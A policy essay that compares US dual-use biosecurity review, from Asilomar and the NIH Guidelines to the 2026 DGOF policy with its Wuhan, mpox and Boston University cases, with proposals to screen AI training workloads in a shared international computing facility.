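# Dual-use research review committees as a model for screening AI computing work

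## Biosecurity review and the screening of AI computing work

Dual-use research review is the system of committees and funding rules that decides whether scientists may carry out, publish, or receive public money for life-science work that could cause serious harm. It began in the 1970s as a safety check on gene splicing and now also covers experiments that might start a pandemic. It is relevant to AI governance because, if countries ever agree to limit AI computing and share what they allow, somebody will have to read the applications and decide which jobs may run. Biologists have about fifty years of experience with such committees, and some of it is discouraging.

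### Accidents and misuse

Research is dual-use when the same knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, gives the example of gene therapy, where the knowledge needed to engineer a therapy can also help someone engineer a pathogen. Many gene therapies use a disabled virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so their developers learn how to get viruses into particular tissues and past the immune system, which would also be useful to an attacker.

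The term "dual-use" could loosely describe most of biology. Regulators therefore use a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for legitimate life-science research whose knowledge, products or technologies someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

"Gain of function" causes more confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, applies the term to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which happens constantly in nature. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe two uses of the phrase. Molecular biologists use it for routine techniques such as gene editing, while in political debate it usually means deliberately making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts.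 Only that small part of the field raises pandemic risk. A pathogen that an experiment has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could cause a pandemic, is an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whatever germ the researchers started from. Since July 2026, US policy has also had a category of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which federal agencies may not fund.

Reviewers also have to distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) defines biosafety as the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure or release. Biosecurity means protecting and accounting for dangerous agents and related information to prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release. For example, biosafety covers a torn glove, and biosecurity covers an employee who steals a vial. One experiment can easily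 raise both kinds of problem, and a person who is good at judging laboratory airflow may not know how a hostile group could use the methods section of a paper.

### What happens to a risky proposal

Under the July 2026 policy, US research that might make a biological agent more dangerous goes through several reviewers between proposal and publication.

1. The researcher decides, before applying for federal money, whether the work is or could become DGOF research, and signs an attestation to that effect. The researcher can drop or redesign the experiment before anyone else has seen it, and must halt it at once, and report it within 24 hours, if it later drifts into the barred category.
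2. The institutional review entity (IRE), a local committee of at least five people with life-science expertise, weighs risks and benefits with the researcher and helps write a risk mitigation plan, the changes and safeguards that become conditions of approval. By withholding its analysis it can keep a proposal from leaving the institution. The older institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews the safety of genetic-engineering work and can refuse it on that ground.
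3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky work that applicants failed to flag. It can refuse a grant, or revoke one later and bar the recipient from federal life-science money for up to five years.
4. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole government, examines potential DGOF research and should, where practicable, send the agency a recommendation within 90 days. It can block federal money by finding that a project belongs in the barred category, though the formal decision stays with the agency.
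5. The journal can reject a paper or ask the authors to remove details. By then the experiment is over, and the policy merely suggests that editors consider extra review.

The last control is weaker than it looks because scientists can publish in other ways. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) noted that researchers increasingly post their papers online before peer review.

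Biosecurity review is deliberately divided among many parties. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework, as summarized in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), treats biological risk as a responsibility shared by scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and governments. The drawback, as in other organizations, is that each reviewer can assume the next one will catch the problem.

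Most of this chain's force comes from federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science funds must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for the particular project. A company that takes none is only strongly encouraged to do the same. This leaves a large gap, since the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that the Congressional Research Service cites. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of novel biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

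### From Asilomar to the July 2026 policy

In 1975 the biologist Paul Berg and four colleagues published the summary statement of a conference at Asilomar, California, on recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different sources. Biosecurity researchers still cite the statement, for instance in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued the NIH Guidelines, which make safety practices a condition of its grants and set out what institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) do. The guidelines remain in force, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a successor that would cover all biohazards and remove some administrative requirements for low-risk research.

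All of this concerned accidents. Misuse became the main concern in 2004, when the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report, which recommended review of "experiments of concern." A federal advisory board then helped establish the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). The government used the term in a 2012 policy for its own agencies and a 2014 policy for research institutions, both of which covered only a short list of agents and experiments.

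By then a dispute had broken out over NIH-funded work, public since 2011, on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. The dispute and some unrelated accidents in government laboratories led the White House to pause funding in October 2014 for selected gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH institute responsible sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. In 2017, a review process called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) replaced the pause. The White House issued guidance that January for any agency that funded such research. The health department, NIH's parent, published its own framework in December, but no other agency ever wrote one.

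In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules into a single policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. That same month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might count as DGOF and directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Gillum and colleagues treat the order as having rescinded that policy. According to the July 2026 document, it replaces the 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 ones.

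The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the ITPRB, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their IREs. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Because the new system is not yet in place, almost all the evidence on how well review works has to come from the rules it replaced.

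### A shared facility for AI computing

The case for limiting AI computing starts with the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and relatively easy to count. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an international ceiling on that number.

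The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave those below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. For runs in between, the applicant's government would submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run in writing before it began, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

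This is already a review system, although it has many facilities and no common body owns them. Other proposals would go further and pool the machines. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* outlines one international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that once ran a shared satellite network. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, in which participating nations would also keep their own means of halting dangerous work. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* makes a more modest proposal for a small coalition of middle powers that would own and govern computing, data and models together.

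No shared facility of this kind exists, and neither does an international cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement is missing. Public computing programs for research do exist. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists the US National AI Research Resource, the European Union's EuroHPC and Japan's ABCI, among others, and recommends tiered access with independent review. These programs widen access to scarce machines, and researchers already apply to use them, so they are useful models for handling applications. However, they do not enforce a treaty limit, and their users do not run them, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes of the American and European programs.

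A shared AI computing facility is one or more data centers that operate under common international rules and to which states, companies and researchers apply for time. Each application is for a workload, a defined piece of computing work such as a training run, a fine-tuning job (further training of an existing model) or a batch of experiments. Workload screening means deciding, before and during use, whether a proposed workload may run and on what conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a reason to screen workloads instead of switching off the chips: AI systems may be creating a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services, so the aim is to stop prohibited work while letting permitted work continue.

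The distinction between accident and misuse applies reasonably well to AI computing work. A screener would have to ask whether a training run could produce a system that its developers cannot control, and whether the applicant, or someone who steals the system, could use it against other people. As in biosecurity review, these questions call for different expertise.

### Capture and overload

Committees of this sort typically fail in two ways. One is capture, in which a reviewer serves the interests of those it reviews, or of those who appoint it, instead of its stated purpose. Biology's review chain leaves room for capture because an IRE belongs to the same university that wants the grant, and under P3CO the health department judged projects that its own agency, NIH, hoped to fund. An international facility would face the same problem among states. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United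 States and China appoint the head of the technical body and can each veto its decisions. The two rivals would presumably watch each other closely, but a third country whose application displeased either would have little protection.

Overload is probably more common. Reviewers receive more proposals than they can read carefully, so approval becomes a formality. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss that year's new policy, and unfunded administrative work was among the participants' main complaints. AI may make the overload worse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that existing ethics boards may have to handle far more proposals once AI systems write them.

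The two failures make each other worse. A reviewer with twenty minutes per file has to rely on the applicant's own description of the risks, so the applicant gains much of the influence that capture would give, even if no one is corrupt. The usual remedy is triage, which means sorting proposals quickly and giving only some a full review, but the results then depend heavily on who does the sorting.

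### Where computing differs from the laboratory

The operator of a computing facility has more direct control over the work it screens than a biology funder does. A funder can withhold money, but it does not own the laboratory or the cultures, and a refused applicant may find another sponsor. A computing operator controls the equipment, so a workload cannot start without its consent, and it can measure the workload as it runs and stop it partway through. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four include approval by an authority before training. It adds that when all the chips sit in controlled facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Biosafety committees have never had a comparable way to stop work.

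This advantage is limited to monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls there to hold up even as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, but they think finding hidden facilities eventually becomes intractable. Controlling the hardware also doesn't show the operator what a job is for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload and have a mix of AI and human reviewers classify each by whether it advances AI capabilities. They concede that this category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases.

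The other difference is volume, which makes computing work harder to screen. The 2014 pause produced 18 letters. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a facility with 100,000 of them running at half speed would take roughly three to four minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft starts to require written approval. Such a facility could in principle complete more than 400 reviewable training runs a day. Real users would ask for fewer and larger runs, so this is an upper limit, but a panel that needs 90 days per case could not keep up with even a small fraction of that number.

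*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the very largest runs at one or two a year for each of a few companies, few enough for a committee to examine each at length. How overloaded a screening body is would therefore depend mostly on where its members set the threshold for review, and there will be pressure to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. To keep catching the same capabilities, reviewers would have to examine smaller and smaller jobs, which are more numerous.

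## Defining which research must be reviewed

Every review system needs a rule for deciding which projects must be reviewed. American officials have written that rule four different ways since 2014, and the same experiment can go ahead without review under one version and lose its funding under another.

### The four rules

The 2014 policy listed 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven experimental effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project combined a listed agent with a listed effect, a local committee judged whether it was dual-use research of concern (DURC). The policy did not cover work on other agents or toxins, however dangerous the experiment.

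Under P3CO review, which the health department added in 2017, the department's agencies had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The framework defined these pathogens by their properties instead of listing them. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the pathogen had to be both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent," and that the experiment had to increase one of those properties. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, and the framework also excluded surveillance and vaccine production.

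The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) used both approaches. Category 1 kept a list but made it much longer. The list included every "select agent" (a dangerous pathogen or toxin whose possession the government regulates by law), everything in NIH's highest risk group for human pathogens and most of the next-highest group. The project also had to involve one of nine effects and amount to DURC. Category 2 had no list and covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make a pandemic-capable pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, or to revive an extinct one. These projects needed a review by the funding agency's parent department as well as the local review. The 2025 executive order came before the policy took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

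The United States Government's 2026 policy drops the list of agents and relies on seven outcomes, which closely follow the seven effects of 2014:

- enhancing the agent's harmful consequences;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection;
- increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of dispersing it;
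- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

The agent can now be almost any organism or toxin that harms people, animals, plants, food or the environment. The policy replaces the list with a second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences." Its examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

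Research that meets this condition is DGOF research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, and federal agencies may not fund it. If it "could potentially result in" one, it is potential DGOF research, and the ITPRB must determine that it is not DGOF research before an agency can fund it.

### One experiment under each rule

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid virus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid. The hybrid was deadlier to mice than Omicron but less deadly than the early strain. Suppose a team had asked NIH to fund this experiment under each of the four rules.

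| Rule | Is the virus covered? | Is the effect covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No. The list has no coronavirus | The question doesn't arise | No review |
| 2017 | Arguably. Covid spreads very easily but kills a small share of patients | Only if the hybrid is more virulent or transmissible than its parent, and it has two parents | Depends on the official who reads the proposal |
| 2024 | Probably. The disease need only be moderate to severe | Probably. Omicron's spike helps the virus evade immunity | Local review and very likely departmental review |
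| 2026 | Yes. Any disease-causing microorganism counts | Probably, for the same reason | ITPRB review, or no federal money if the risk is "substantial" |

Under the 2014 rule, the answer takes a minute to find and doesn't depend on how dangerous the hybrid is. Under the 2017 rule, two careful officials could easily disagree, because the hybrid is more virulent than Omicron but less virulent than the early strain. None of the four rules specifies which parent to use for the comparison, although the choice has mattered less since 2024, when immune evasion began to count as an enhancement.

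### Likelihood and severity

GAO found that the health department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that some people could read it as more likely than not and others as certain. The framework referred readers to an earlier report for examples, but those examples mostly repeated the definition. Officials at the department and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conceded that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear, yet the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance advising staff to refer doubtful cases. The vagueness was serious because the department's reviewers could examine only the research that funding agencies sent them.

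Under the 2024 policy, an outcome was reasonably anticipated if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood," which excluded results that they considered technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition gives no numerical threshold, but it rules out both readings that GAO's expert had described. The 2026 policy uses almost the same words to define a different phrase, "has the potential." It does not define "substantial risk" or "could potentially result in," the phrases that determine whether a project is barred or may still be funded.

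The word "highly" caused a different problem. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the federal panel that advises on these rules, concluded in early 2023 that a test limited to highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogens could miss dangerous work. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), reporting on an earlier draft for *The New York Times*, gave the example of Covid, which has a low fatality rate but devastated the world because it is so contagious. A virus that kills one in 200 of the people it infects would kill five million if it infected a billion.

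The board's January 2023 draft also recommended removing some of the exclusions for surveillance and vaccine research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023). The government's 2024 policy followed part of the board's advice by dropping "highly", but it still treated surveillance and vaccine work as typically outside Category 2. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the policy as an expansion of review, but narrower than the previous year's proposal.

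Another weakness of the 2017 definition concerned viruses not yet shown to infect people. EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study how SARS-like bat coronaviruses might emerge. NIH decided that the grant did not need departmental review. Its officials reasoned that novel bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans and so could not be potential pandemic pathogens. They also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. In its second year, the project reported building SARS-like hybrids, which NIH then flagged as a risk. The officials' reasoning followed the definition, but it meant that not knowing whether a virus could infect people became a reason not to review work on it. The 2024 policy closed this gap by covering any pathogen that an experiment could reasonably be expected to turn into a pandemic threat.

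### Lists against outcomes

The White House presents the 2026 test as clearer, and the United States Government's summary calls it "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective policies. Microbiologists mostly disagree. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the definitions are broad, the line between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous, and the penalty for getting it wrong is high. Scientists in that position will probably avoid useful experiments that come near the line.

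Tuberculosis shows that the worry is reasonable. The 2024 policy exempted the tuberculosis bacterium from Category 1 by name, whereas many of the projects suspended under the executive order's similar list of outcomes concern tuberculosis. Those outcomes include drug resistance, a central problem in treating the disease. A list can therefore also protect research, by exempting germs that are well understood.

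The main argument against lists is that they go out of date. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight has to be flexible. The select agent list is an example. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told regulators about planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. CDC responded by adding hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus to the list, but not until November. The new entry did not cover the Boston University hybrid, which was made from two strains of SARS-CoV-2.

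CDC could have listed SARS-CoV-2 itself, but listing a germ affects everyone who handles it. Its officials told GAO that hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to report each time they identified the virus in a patient sample, and that only registered laboratories could have manipulated it to develop treatments. The law let CDC waive these requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days, and the pandemic had already lasted more than two years. An outcome test avoids this problem because it applies to the experiment, so hospitals can test patients for a virus that laboratories need permission to alter.

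Outcome tests are also the only way to cover organisms that don't exist yet. The 2026 policy, for instance, covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. In principle, the 2024 combination looks like the best of the four designs, because it gave researchers a quick answer for known hazards and kept a broader test for new ones. However, COGR, an association of research universities, expected it to substantially increase the number of projects that local committees would have to evaluate at least once.

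### Research without federal money

All four rules depend on federal funding, but they differ in how far they extend beyond it. The 2017 framework applied only to proposals submitted to the health department's agencies. The 2014 policy required any institution that received federal life-science money to review its work on the 15 agents, whoever paid for it. The 2026 policy also covers research without federal funding and adds an annual report to the government on potential DGOF and DGOF research that other sponsors fund. A company without federal money that ignores the policy risks only its eligibility for later grants and contracts.

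The select agent program is the only health department program that covers fully private laboratories, because the law regulates possession of the germs themselves, but it applies only to germs on its list. White House officials told GAO that they had aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded work because they understood that federal money supported most research of this kind, but they could not say how much was privately funded. In 2009, GAO recommended that a single body periodically evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House rejected the idea. The 2026 policy states that stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation, and it leaves the question of privately funded research for an interagency group to explore.

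A rule attached to computing would resemble the select agent program more than a grant condition, because it would apply to anyone who needs the machines, including wealthy companies as well as universities. Chips are also easier to control than germs in one respect, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of virus from one vial or collect it from an animal, whereas making an advanced chip takes a factory that very few companies can build.

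However, such a rule covers only work that requires scarce hardware. A small fine-tuning job can run on a few machines outside the shared facility, and its owner can avoid review as easily as a privately funded biologist can. As algorithms improve, more work will fall outside the rule.

### Research done entirely on computers

The 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on purely computational biology encouraged institutions to review work that could produce models "directly enabling" the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent. The 2026 policy exempts such work unless a listed foreign party takes part.

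The policy gives no reason for this, but its structure mostly explains it. DGOF research is by definition research "with a biological agent," and a design stored on a computer is not one. The foreign exception comes from a separate ban on life-science research involving entities of concern. That ban depends on who takes part, and it covers software projects because the policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics. The government also wants more of this research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology, but the group has no stated power to stop a project.

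The exemption is somewhat inconsistent, because the same policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible negative consequences of research. Zimmer and Mueller reported in 2022 that the advisory board had also discussed the risk from software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

*Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' record of an April 2025 workshop with 250 participants, offers some support for the exemption. Computational research typically poses no risk by itself, and turning a design into a working organism still takes specialized knowledge and a laboratory. But several participants warned that a harmless result can become dangerous when combined with other data or tools. They also doubted that reviewers could judge a model by its intended use. A model built to predict what proteins do could help someone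 engineer a harmful agent, much as a general-purpose 3D printer can make a gun.

Workshop participants favored sorting projects into tiers, so that low-risk work could proceed and be shared openly while riskier work received a further assessment. Many wanted this assessment to start long before publication, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. Several proposed "if-then" commitments, in which developers or regulators agree in advance on what they will do if a model turns out to have a particular ability. These were individual opinions, and the workshop did not adopt recommendations.

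### Triggers for AI workloads

A body that screens AI workloads could not copy the computational exemption, since everything it reviews happens on computers. It could require review based on the amount of computing, the subject area, or the capability that the applicant seeks or should reasonably expect.

The amount of computing is the easiest criterion to measure. An operator can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, without trusting the applicant's description. For example, 1,000 H100 chips running at half speed for ten days perform about 4 × 10^23 operations. Some judgment is still necessary, because an applicant can split one large run into several small ones, or start from a model for which another developer has already done most of the computation. The rules would have to specify when related jobs count as one. Like the name of a pathogen, the amount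 of computing is quick to check but indicates little about the purpose of the work.

A subject trigger might cover workloads involving biology, hacking or AI research itself. Reviewers can partly check a workload's subject by inspecting its code and training data. For example, a model trained mostly on virus genomes is easy to recognize. General-purpose models are harder to classify because their training data covers nearly every subject. A strict trigger would require review of all of them, while one based on the applicant's stated purpose would miss the repurposing that worried the workshop's participants. Subject lists would also need to exempt routine work, the AI equivalent of tuberculosis research, to avoid suspending it.

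A capability trigger addresses the danger most directly but requires the most judgment. Reviewers can often tell from a proposal what capability an applicant is seeking, but they have to forecast what the work can reasonably be expected to produce. GAO's findings suggest that a screening body should define how likely a dangerous capability must be to require review, and illustrate that threshold with real borderline cases, before the first application arrives. It should also choose a baseline for measuring increases in capability, which the biology rules failed to do. A fine-tuned model may be far more capable than the model it started from but no more capable than one anybody can already download. Reviewers who use different baselines will therefore reach different answers, as they could with the Boston University hybrid.

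Testing can replace part of the forecast with measurement. The operator can pause a run, test the partly trained model and stop the work if the model scores above a limit agreed in advance. This is an if-then commitment that the operator can enforce by shutting off the computers. People still have to choose the tests and the limit, and a model may acquire a dangerous ability that none of the tests covers.

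## How proposals are declared and referred

In American biology, the scientist who wants to run an experiment is the first to judge whether it meets the definition of risky research. Colleagues at the same institution, the agency funding the work and sometimes a government panel can then disagree, but only if the project reaches them.

### The route to government review

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit of the health department's procedures, describes how proposals moved under P3CO review. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, made most of the decisions.

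A reviewer's "no" could mean refusing the project, which stopped the experiment, or deciding that the project did not need a closer look, which ended the scrutiny and let the experiment go ahead.

| Who answers | Question | Effect of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher, alone | Might the special rules cover this work? | The proposal moves on as ordinary research unless someone else objects |
| The local committee, by vote | Is the work acceptable? | NIH will not fund it |
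| The same committee | Does it raise dual-use or pandemic concerns? | The proposal goes to NIH without a warning |
| The NIH program officer who manages the grant, often alone | Do the peer reviewers or the safety checklist point to a problem? | NIAID's specialists may never see the proposal |
| NIAID's review committee | Does it need departmental review? | The department never sees it |
| The department's P3CO group | Is the work acceptable for funding? | The enhancement work gets no federal money |

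The researcher and the program officer can each end the scrutiny without anyone else's agreement. Committee reviews can also leave only a brief record. The June 2025 minutes of the biosafety committee at one of NIH's own laboratories cover a proposal to infect bats with viruses, in some cases through the air (NIH, 2025). The two sentences on misuse record only that members discussed the dual-use and pandemic potential of the experiments and agreed that there were no concerns. The committee approved the work 8–0. Its members may well have been right, but an outsider can't tell how they reached their conclusion. NIH only began requiring institutions to post such minutes online in June 2025.

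When a project seemed to need departmental review, NIAID's committee could also let the applicant choose whether to undergo the review, remove or modify the part of the project that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Some risky experiments may therefore have been dropped or changed at this stage without being publicly counted.

### Four referrals

By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to the department. GAO reports that three became acceptable after changes or the removal of some elements, and that the fourth received no money.

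ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, coordinated the reviews and gives the history of each on its web page *Research Reviews*. Two of the proposals were studies of how bird flu viruses spread between mammals. NIH had funded both before the 2014 pause and referred them in 2018, and the reviewers accepted them with changes because they found no safer method that would answer the same question equally well. The other two reached the department in 2019 and 2024, and the reviewers rejected the enhancement work in both. In seven years, the only enhancement projects they approved were ones NIH was already supporting before the framework existed.

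Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins listed in the DURC policies. Because a grant usually runs for several years, adding up the annual figures would count many projects more than once. Even in 2018, the busiest year, there were only two referrals.

Most of the projects in the larger number used a listed agent without enhancing it, so the ratio isn't evidence that NIH kept hundreds of dangerous projects away from the department. An attempt to find a better anthrax treatment, for example, would be in the larger number but would have had no reason to go to the department. The two counts also cover different germs. The DURC list has no coronaviruses, so experiments like those in Wuhan and Boston don't appear in the larger number.

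The figures show that the department's panel was not overloaded. It was also fairly demanding, since no project got through unchanged. NIH and the institutions below it must therefore have made almost all the decisions about what counted as enhancement, so how well the system worked depends on how good those decisions were.

Funding agencies have to report to the White House the number of projects with listed agents that they expect to produce one of the seven experimental effects, and the number that qualify as DURC. Either number would be a more useful denominator, but the department has not published them. GAO recommended that the department release the outcomes of its risk reviews and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. Without such figures, the best evidence on referral comes from individual cases that journalists, litigants and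 members of Congress have uncovered.

### The Wuhan experiments, 2016

The most detailed record concerns EcoHealth Alliance's bat coronavirus grant. It dates from the 2014 pause, before P3CO existed, when NIH staff had to decide which experiments the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* quotes the internal emails, which the advocacy group obtained through a lawsuit. The group is a harsh critic of NIH, but the emails are informative on their own.

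When EcoHealth reported its SARS-like hybrids in May 2016, its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had already built two of them. EcoHealth wanted to test how well the hybrids infected cells and mice, and to build similar ones from MERS. The program officer, Erik Stemmy, and a grants specialist asked for an explanation. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied on June 8 that the team had made the viruses the previous September and believed that the pause did not apply because the viruses were SARS-like and not SARS. He wrote that the parent strain, WIV-1, had never been shown to infect people, and that an earlier study suggested the hybrids would not be more dangerous. He promised to stop work and notify NIH if they proved to be more dangerous.

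Daszak's letter also cited a second paper, published three months earlier, but did not mention its conclusion that viruses in the WIV-1 group could infect humans directly. One of the hybrids carried the spike gene of another bat virus, SHC014. In 2015, Daszak had told *Nature* that new findings made SHC014 "a clear and present danger."

Stemmy caught one mistake in the letter, which named a biosafety committee in North Carolina as the overseer of experiments in China. Daszak called this a clerical error. On June 30, Stemmy summarized the plan for more than a dozen colleagues and asked whether they had any concerns. After a reminder, a branch chief, Linda Lambert, answered that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause." She thought the MERS work had more potential for gain of function but was satisfied with the promise to stop. Three colleagues then replied that they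 agreed or had no concerns. NIH sent its approval on July 7.

One of the three, Irene Glowinski, kept asking questions after the letter had gone out, including whether NIH had to approve the Wuhan laboratory's containment. That led another branch chief, Dennis Dixon, to ask whether the hybrids needed clearance from the select agent program, since they contained a gene from SARS, a listed agent. He decided that one gene "should be OK" if it was not the sole cause of disease. Nobody asked CDC, which jointly runs the program.

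Daszak and Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, later testified to Congress that the work did not meet the definition of gain-of-function research that the pause covered. One hybrid virus grew much better than its parent in mice with human genes, which led to a dispute over the conditions of the grant. NIH said nobody had expected this, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. The viruses were genetically too distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have produced it. Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee concluded that the Republican investigation had not substantiated the claim that EcoHealth created the pandemic virus.

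Lambert's reading of the pause was arguable, because the text named SARS viruses without saying how similar a related virus had to be to count. The bigger weakness was that the reviewers relied on the applicant for nearly all their evidence about the risk. They spotted an inconsistency within the file but apparently did not look up what Daszak's sources said. Stemmy also asked only for concerns, so a colleague who hadn't read the proposal could give the same answer as one who had studied it carefully.

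### The mpox experiment, 2015–2024

In the mpox case, Bernard Moss, a NIAID virologist, declared his plan to move genes from the deadlier of the two main types of mpox virus into the type that spreads more easily. NIH's biosafety committee approved the project on June 30, 2015. Neither the 2014 pause nor the list of 15 agents covered mpox, so the main check was a committee at the agency that employed Moss. The trouble came when Congress asked about the project.

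The plan became public in September 2022, when Moss described it to *Science*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, soon under Republican control, began to investigate. The committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) lists denials that the experiment had been "formally proposed" or "planned": a letter from the health department in April 2023, one from Moss in June and written statements in September. The minutes of the 2015 meeting contradict these denials. Committee staff could not see key documents until March 2024, and then only on the agency's terms, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Fauci's institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media*.

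Axios (2024) reported that the department eventually admitted the team had received approval. NIAID maintains that nobody carried out the experiment. That may be true, since scientists get permission for many experiments they never do, but House committee staff complained in their report that the agency produced no emails or laboratory notebooks from the time to support it. A separate select agent approval, for a hybrid of the two types, remained in force until May 2023, after the investigation had begun.

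The staff estimated that the hybrid could have killed up to 15 percent of those infected and that each patient could have infected up to 2.4 others. This is a worst-case estimate from a partisan report, but the argument for better records doesn't depend on it. An approval for an experiment of this kind remained in place for years, and when Congress asked, the agency could not or would not promptly establish whether it had given permission and whether the work had taken place.

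### Boston University, 2022

The Boston University hybrid raised the question of whom the researchers had to tell. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, but NIAID learned that it involved a hybrid virus after the team posted its results. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, told reporters the grant application had not made this clear. With proper notice, she said, NIAID could have sent the work to the department's committee, according to Physician's Weekly.

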